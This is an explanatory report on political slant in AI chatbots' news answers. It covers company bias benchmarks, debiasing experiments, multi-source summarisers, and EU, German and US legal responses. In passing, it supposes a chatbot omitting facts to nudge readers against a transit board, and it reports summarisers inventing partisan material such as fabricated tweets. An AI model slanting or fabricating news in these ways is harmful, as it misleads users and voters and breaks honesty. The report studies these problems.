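Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The worst of the older models, o3, scored 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. Asymmetric coverage was one of the three most common problems. Answers were close to objective when the question was neutral or slightly slanted, but not when it was emotionally charged, and charged liberal questions reduced objectivity more than charged conservative ones. Even OpenAI's own reference answers, written as examples of objectivity, didn't score zero.

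OpenAI also estimates that under 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT's real responses show signs of political bias. The total includes responses unrelated to politics, such as recipes and code. If, hypothetically, one response in 200 concerned politics, 0.01 percent of all responses would equal 2 percent of the political ones.

For news, the most important limitation is that OpenAI left web search out of the test, because separate systems retrieve and choose sources. The test therefore can't detect when a chatbot relies on one candidate's imitation newspaper. Asymmetric coverage also concerns perspectives more than facts. The favourable Port Ellery summary mentions that most speakers opposed the fare rise, so a grader who saw only the summary might accept that it covers both sides. The grader would have no way to know about the $24 million deficit or the director's pay rise.

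Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses equal treatment as its standard. The test used 1,350 pairs of requests that differed only in their political side, such as one to argue for the Democrats' health policy and one for the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers were equally helpful, detailed and well supported. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89 and Meta's Llama 4 66. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports 95 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Sonnet 4.6.

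Anthropic used Claude to grade Claude's own answers as well as those of other models, so the grades could be biased in Claude's favor. When GPT-5 graded the same answers, it agreed with Claude on even-handedness 92 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent agreement between human graders in a similar test. But agreement between models doesn't settle what counts as even-handed. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer was clearly more persuasive or merely noted that the issue was complex, while Claude failed them. This difference affected Llama 4 the most, so Llama 4's low score partly reflects the choice of grader.

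A paired test works for essays because each request has a mirror image, but a news question such as "What did the transit board decide?" has none. A model that could write the favourable and hostile Port Ellery summaries equally well on request would do very well on a paired test, yet might still produce the favourable one whenever a user simply asked for the news. The test mostly measures whether a model can slant its writing equally well for either side when asked, whereas news readers get what it writes by default. A closer equivalent for news would be to give the model two versions of an article with the parties swapped and compare the summaries.

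Anthropic's 2026 update also includes a test of web search, with over 600 questions about the American midterm elections. The two Claude models searched 92 and 95 percent of the time, but the test didn't measure which sources they found or how they used them.

Both companies also have written rules. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) cites the Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, and describes ChatGPT as designed not to manipulate users or "conceal relevant facts or viewpoints to nudge them in a particular direction". Anthropic says its equivalent document, Claude's constitution, includes the principle that Claude should treat different political views with equal depth, engagement and rigour.

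These two commitments set different standards. A summary of the fare vote could satisfy the principle of equal treatment by giving supporters and opponents a sentence each, even if it left out the cuts to evening routes. If the chatbot left them out to make the board look bad, it would break OpenAI's rule. To check for this, OpenAI would have to compare the answer with the pages the chatbot had retrieved, but its published bias test excludes searches.

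## What reduces slant or its effect on readers?

A Port Ellery resident who distrusts a summary of the fare vote could have a chatbot rewrite it in neutral language, read a version that draws on several outlets, or open the articles behind it. Lawmakers and courts can also pressure the company that runs the chatbot. Most of these remedies probably reduce slant or its effect, but several have side effects that could make the problem worse.

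### Milder words and milder claims

The simplest remedy is to replace loaded words. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, tested this on opinion headlines from MSNBC, a left-leaning American news channel. They picked the ten headlines, each with a one-line teaser, that conservatives in a pretest had trusted least out of 20. They then had OpenAI's o3-mini replace emotive words with milder ones, instructing it to keep the facts, viewpoint and grammar unchanged. One headline called Donald Trump's "new attack on the Civil Rights Act" a "license to discriminate". In the milder version, "attack" became "criticism" and "license" became "permission". In April 2025, 176 Republicans rated all ten headlines, seeing a randomly chosen version of each.

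The milder words had no detectable effect. Trust rose by 0.05 points on a seven-point scale, with a margin of error of 0.12 either way, so a true gain of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. A separate group of 100 conservatives saw both versions of the headlines side by side, which people rarely do, and rated the milder ones as slightly less biased, at 59.4 on a 100-point scale compared with 63.1.

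In July 2025, Feroz and Kunst showed 176 conservatives and 172 liberals the same headlines with a deeper rewrite, in which the model could restructure sentences. It described Trump's move as "viewed as permitting discrimination". The researchers also had o3-mini simulate each participant, using that person's age, gender, race and answers to questions about politics and the media. The table shows by how many points each rewrite changed the ratings. An asterisk marks a change that wasn't statistically significant.

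| Rating | Milder words: conservatives | Milder words: simulated conservatives | Reframing: conservatives | Reframing: simulated conservatives | Reframing: liberals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased against the reader's side (0 to 6) | −0.09* | −0.44 | −0.38 | −0.96 | 0.05* |
| Trustworthy (1 to 7) | 0.05* | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Tells the whole story (1 to 7) | −0.01* | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.03* |
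| Open to considering the view (1 to 7) | 0.04* | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.10* |

Reframing the headlines raised conservatives' trust in them, and liberals also trusted them slightly more. The effect is still small. Trust ratings in the pretest had a standard deviation of about 1.7, so a gain of 0.41 points is a d of roughly 0.2. A difference of one standard deviation in familiarity with a topic went with 0.89 points more trust, more than twice that gain.

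It is also doubtful whether the reframed headlines were neutral, because the instructions were to lower the emotional intensity and match "a conservative communication style". Conservatives may have liked the headlines because they were written in their own style. Nobody has tested liberal readers on Fox News headlines rewritten in a liberal style, so it isn't clear whether the result would hold in both directions.

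The reframing also changed what the headlines claimed. "Viewed as permitting discrimination" reports somebody's opinion, while the original stated as a fact that the order was a license to discriminate. Other conservatives who compared the original and reframed headlines judged that a factual claim had changed 38 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for the milder words. Feroz and Kunst argue that these changes don't explain the results, because the effects stayed the same when they controlled for how similar in meaning people had rated each pair. That check can't settle much, because each pair has a single rating that applies equally to the original and the rewrite, so adding it to the analysis would barely change the estimated difference between them. A better check would be whether the effect was larger for the pairs whose meaning had changed most.

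Reframing could even strengthen the effect of a one-sided selection of facts. Suppose a model rewrote the hostile Port Ellery summary in a style that appealed to supporters of the fare rise. The summary would still leave out the seven-year gap and the rider survey, but supporters would have less reason to distrust it. Feroz and Kunst see a similar danger with false stories, and recommend reframing only material that somebody has checked. That precaution wouldn't help here, because the hostile summary would pass a fact-check.

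Feroz and Kunst repeated the simulation with five more OpenAI models, and all six wrongly predicted that milder words would work. Three of them predicted a backlash among liberals that didn't happen. All six also predicted that reframing would work best on people with strong political identities, but it worked best on people with little trust in the media. The newest model, GPT-5, made some of the largest errors. A newsroom that tested its rewrites only on simulated readers would have adopted the milder wording, which had no effect on real readers.

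### Undoing a known change

A model that rewrites an ordinary news story has no neutral original to aim for, so it is hard to tell how much slant it has removed. Liu (2026), in *Recognizing Is Not Reversing*, got round this by adding the slant first. Liu took 60 short news articles and had one model, GLM-5.2, slant each of them in nine ways without adding or removing facts. It used three methods, each at three strengths:

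- It changed evaluative words.
- It changed the grammar, for example by making a different person the subject of a sentence.
- It moved information up or down the article.

Each change favoured or disfavoured somebody in the story, and GLM-5.2 kept a record of every edit. Three other models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen-Plus and Kimi-K2.6), which never saw the originals, then read the 540 slanted articles. They said what kind of slant, if any, each article had and in which direction, then used their own diagnosis to rewrite it with the same facts and as little framing as possible.

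Liu measured success with a reversal rate:

reversal rate = edits undone ÷ edits made

If GLM-5.2 had put four loaded words into an article and the rewrite removed one of them, the rate would be 25 percent. The actual rates were 4.4 percent for DeepSeek, 5.4 for Kimi and 6.8 for Qwen. The models were much better at keeping the facts, with scores of about 0.84 out of 1. (Software calculated those scores by matching words and numbers, so a good paraphrase may have counted as a lost fact.)

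| What GLM-5.2 had changed | Reversed by DeepSeek | Reversed by Qwen | Reversed by Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative words | 4.7% | 7.8% | 4.1% |
| Grammar | 6.1% | 7.8% | 9.1% |
| Order | 1.2% | 2.5% | 3.8% |

Changes in order were the hardest to reverse, probably because no individual sentence looks odd. The word "hike" looks out of place in a neutral report, but it seems normal to mention the planned cuts to Port Ellery's evening routes in the last sentence.

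Diagnosing the slant correctly helped only a little. When a model had identified both the kind of slant and its direction, it reversed 7.1 percent of the edits, compared with 4.9 percent otherwise. DeepSeek correctly recognised that the order of one article favoured somebody, but kept the order. A model can make this kind of diagnosis without knowing which paragraph to move or where to put it. The gain of 2.2 points may not be due to the diagnosis, because stronger slants were easier to diagnose and to reverse. Letting the models reason before answering made no consistent difference.

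These numbers don't mean that 95 percent of the slant survived, because Liu told the models to write a fair version, not to restore the original wording. Suppose the original article had "raised the fare", GLM-5.2 changed it to "hiked the fare", and the rewrite had "increased the fare". The slant would be gone, but a strict scorer might not count the edit as undone. This could happen even more easily with order, since eight facts can appear in 40,320 orders and plenty of those would be fair. The original articles may also have been slanted.

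On the other hand, a rewrite that leaves the slanted order exactly as it was, as DeepSeek's did, has presumably left the slant there too. The reversal rate would also miss any new slant that a rewrite introduced. So the experiment is good evidence that the models mostly failed to find and undo what GLM-5.2 had done, and weaker evidence about how slanted their versions would seem to a reader. To measure that, researchers could have people rate all three versions without knowing which was which, and calculate

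share of slant removed = (slanted − rewritten) ÷ (slanted − original)

where each term is the average rating of that version. If the original scored 1, the slanted version 5 and the rewrite 4, the model would have removed a quarter of the added slant.

The low reversal rates are compatible with the audit of browser summaries, in which about 31 percent of slanted articles came out less slanted. A rewrite that must keep every fact has to reword loaded sentences, which is harder than leaving them out, as a summary can.

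### Reports from several sides

A summary based on the Fox, New York Times and Al Jazeera reports could have mentioned the captives in Samarra, the anger of local people and the bodies in the hospital. A rewrite of any one report could not have added details found only in the other two.

In *NeuS*, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2022) built an early system of this kind. They trained and tested models on 3,564 groups of reports from AllSides, a website that matches left, centre and right outlets' reports on the same event and adds a neutral summary by an expert. The models' task was to write the expert's summary from the three reports. The best model wrote a neutral headline first, then used it to guide the rest of the summary.

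The researchers scored slant by finding clearly positive or negative words that the expert hadn't used and adding up their emotional intensity, as rated in a published dictionary. The source articles scored 10.4 on average, summaries from the best general-purpose summariser 3.3 and those from the researchers' own model 2.5. When people compared 50 pairs of summaries, the one they judged more biased had the higher score 80 percent of the time.

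The drop from 10.4 to 2.5 makes the model look better than it was. Because the score is a sum, three articles together score higher than one short summary even if their language is no more emotional. The score also doesn't measure which facts were selected, so a bland summary that gave only one side's facts could get a very low score.

In one example from Lee and colleagues, a right-leaning outlet's article about a new congressional investigation of Trump called the earlier Russia probe "a waste of time and taxpayer money", and one of the simpler systems copied that sentence as its summary. The summary from Lee and colleagues' model was much more neutral. It said that a House committee had requested documents from 81 people and entities, but it named the Intelligence Committee instead of the Judiciary Committee. Two other systems, built to combine several documents, produced the most slanted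 summaries, apparently in part because they invented partisan material. One made up tweets in which Trump attacked the press.

Those models are now very old. Huang and colleagues found that more recent open models gave centrist material too little space, and they tried to correct this with four kinds of instruction, which they tested on a medium-sized model from each of three families. Step-by-step guidance on representing different viewpoints gave the most consistent results, but no instruction improved every measure in every family. Telling the models which way each outlet leaned lowered the quality of the summaries.

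In all three families, summaries written with instructions to be fair mentioned fewer of the people, organisations and places in the source articles than summaries written without those instructions. Asking for fairness can therefore lead a model to leave out more of the story. None of the instructions did much to preserve the source articles' tone toward the main people involved.

Huang and colleagues then had the largest model in each family compare summaries by the other models in that family and pick the fairest. This gave the political sides more equal space in the Llama family, changed little for Qwen, and made Gemma's summaries worse on most measures. Having one model supervise another is therefore not a reliable fix either, at least with these models.

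Neither team measured readers' opinions. A useful follow-up study would give people a combined summary, a summary of a single article or all three articles, and compare what they concluded. The earlier research on competing frames suggests that a combined summary would have less effect on opinion, as long as it included a strong point from each side.

### Warnings, links and follow-up questions

The remedies so far change the text, whereas warnings try to make readers more careful. Messages implying that ChatGPT was biased against the reader's party reduced its persuasive effect by just 28 percent, though they worked better than labels that only disclose AI authorship.

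A general warning also gives readers a reason to doubt every summary, without helping them tell fair summaries from slanted ones. A reader of the hostile Port Ellery summary would gain more from a note such as "this summary leaves out a survey in which most riders accepted the increase". But a system that could identify that omission could add the survey to the summary instead.

Links to sources let readers find out for themselves. Lee and colleagues recommend that a neutral summary never appear without them. But links can't do much if few people use them properly. Suppose a slanted summary shifts opinion by d = 0.14, and reading the full article removes the effect completely. If all of the 42 percent of chatbot news users who say they always or often click through did this every time, the average effect would be

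0.58 × 0.14 ≈ 0.08

This is a best case, because many of those people presumably only glance at the article, and reading it may not help if the article itself is slanted.

Readers can also ask the chatbot about the slant, but "Is this article biased?" seems a poor question. When the three models in Liu's experiment read the unaltered original articles, DeepSeek reported a problem in 17 percent of them, Qwen in 25 percent and Kimi in 75 percent. In the slanted articles, DeepSeek and Qwen correctly identified both the kind of slant and its direction only 13 percent of the time, and Kimi 31 percent. Kimi apparently found more of the real slant partly because it reported problems so often.

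Readers might do better to ask for a counter-frame, for example "What facts would a supporter of the fare rise want to add?" That request doesn't depend on the model noticing a slant. A reader of the hostile summary could learn about the rise in consumer prices and the rider survey, if the chatbot's search found them. Nobody seems to have tested whether asking such questions changes readers' opinions. Chong and Druckman found that a weak counterargument can strengthen the original frame, so a feeble answer from the chatbot could do more harm than no answer. Readers also have to suspect that something is missing before they think to ask.

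### What European law covers

Two European laws might make companies reduce slant. The AI Act puts duties on companies that develop, sell or use AI systems, and most of these duties apply before a product reaches the market. The Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines, and focuses on what they spread. Fines can reach 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover under the AI Act and 6 percent under the Digital Services Act.

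Kuenzler and Schmid argue that neither law was written to address what they call communication bias, in which a model systematically favours some social, cultural or political perspectives. A model can do this without producing false or illegal material. They think these laws would reduce such bias only as a by-product of other aims.

They are mostly right about the AI Act. Its rules on biased training data apply to high-risk systems and cover biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination. A summary that flatters the Port Ellery transit board causes none of these harms. Companies that make general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of the training data, and the makers of the most powerful ones must also test them for serious risks. A company could meet all these requirements and still release a model with a slant.

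Kuenzler and Schmid go a little too far, though, in saying that no existing framework considers how language models might affect votes. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems intended to influence elections or how people vote. The word "intended" weakens this provision, which could cover a chatbot that a campaign sets up to win votes but not a news chatbot that influences voters by accident.

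Their argument is weaker for search engines under the Digital Services Act. Any search engine with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU has to assess and reduce risks to public debate, elections and the variety of the media. Google Search is one of these, so the duty could well cover a steady lean in its AI summaries, and search summaries reach far more people than chatbots do. It is unclear whether the law applies at all to a chatbot that isn't part of a large platform or search engine, and Kuenzler and Schmid expect most such products to escape the strictest rules. Even for Google, the law doesn't specify how much lean would count as a risk.

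They propose more competition and more user control alongside existing rules. Bringing language models under the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest technology companies can favour their own services and use other firms' data, could increase competition. They accept that more models could also mean more bad ones. The bigger problem is that competition does little to reduce a slant that the competing models share.

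User control could backfire. Kuenzler and Schmid want users to have a say in how companies collect data, train models and evaluate the results, and to set some of the conditions for the content they receive. But they also warn that answers tailored to users' preferences can create echo chambers. Someone who can choose a chatbot's lean may well choose one that matches their own. In earlier experiments, people who picked their own articles tended to keep their first opinion. A setting that let users ask for more facts from the other side would avoid this, but people might not turn it on.

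Their most useful suggestion may be the less prominent one of letting outside auditors and approved researchers examine the models, as the Digital Services Act already does for large platforms. With access to the training text, the hidden instructions and the search, they could change one at a time to find where a slant came from. But they would have to test actual news answers. Kuenzler and Schmid suggest comparing models' answers with political parties' positions, but in Yoo and Shin's experiment, a model's answers to political questions were a poor guide to the slant of its articles.

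### Whose words are in a search summary?

A German court has been stricter about who is responsible for an AI summary. In May 2026, Munich's regional court, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop showing several false claims about two related publishing companies. The publishers had found the claims in January by searching for one company's name with the German word for a scam. According to Google's AI Overview, the company was known for dubious practices, lured customers into subscriptions and kept changing its name. The publishers said the overview had confused them with unrelated firms. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation of the order.

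Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual. The court held that AI Overviews are Google's own content, so Google couldn't rely on the exemptions for companies that merely host or link to other people's material. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* summarises the court's reasons: the overviews are phrased in new words, they included claims that appeared in none of the sources, and the victims would otherwise have had no legal remedy.

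The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the court rejected Google's argument that users were responsible for checking the results. Parts of the overview had a symbol that users could click to see the sources, but the court's decision seems reasonable given how few people click.

The decision is an interim injunction from a lower court, and Google said in June that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). The ruling also concerns false statements about particular companies, but an accurate summary that favours one side of a fare dispute would not obviously give anyone grounds to sue. Still, if the text is Google's own, the company can't easily blame its source websites for a slanted summary.

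Liability of this kind could also introduce a slant. A company may have to pay for wrongly accusing a publisher of fraud, but usually not for leaving out a true accusation. An operator is therefore safest mentioning fewer accusations, even well-supported ones, against anyone who might sue. Summaries would then favor businesses that can afford lawyers, and readers would have no way to notice the omissions.

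### When the government defines neutrality

The United States has tried to require neutrality, but only in models that the government buys. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The White House budget office gave agencies detailed guidance in December 2025. Developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. Developers can meet this requirement partly by disclosing documents such as the model's standing instructions.

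The order doesn't regulate what a public chatbot tells its users about the news, but it may still affect those users, because a company that sells to the government might not want to maintain a separate model for everyone else. Like the election rule in the AI Act, the order is mainly about deliberate slant. If a model leans because of its training text or because a search found one candidate's imitation newspaper, its developer hasn't deliberately put in any judgement.

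A government can use a neutrality rule to impose its own slant. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma. Many Americans would agree, but many others would call that a political opinion, so the definition of neutrality already favors one political side. A later president could keep the rule and change the example.

Kuenzler and Schmid make a similar objection to European rules on content. Governments can abuse broad terms such as "public safety", and have used them to justify restricting speech and even shutting down the internet. The European Commission, which enforces much of the law on AI, is a political body. They also point out that when a few companies control most of the answers, officials who want to influence public opinion need to pressure only those companies. Government influence can also extend abroad, since text scripted by the Chinese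 government has apparently affected even foreign models.

If officials decide which answers are neutral, they can reward the ones they like. They don't make that decision under a rule that only requires a company to publish its standing instructions and give researchers access, and the public could use the information to criticise a slant that the government preferred. Such a rule wouldn't remove slant on its own, though, and a model's answers can be slanted for other reasons even when its published instructions look fair.
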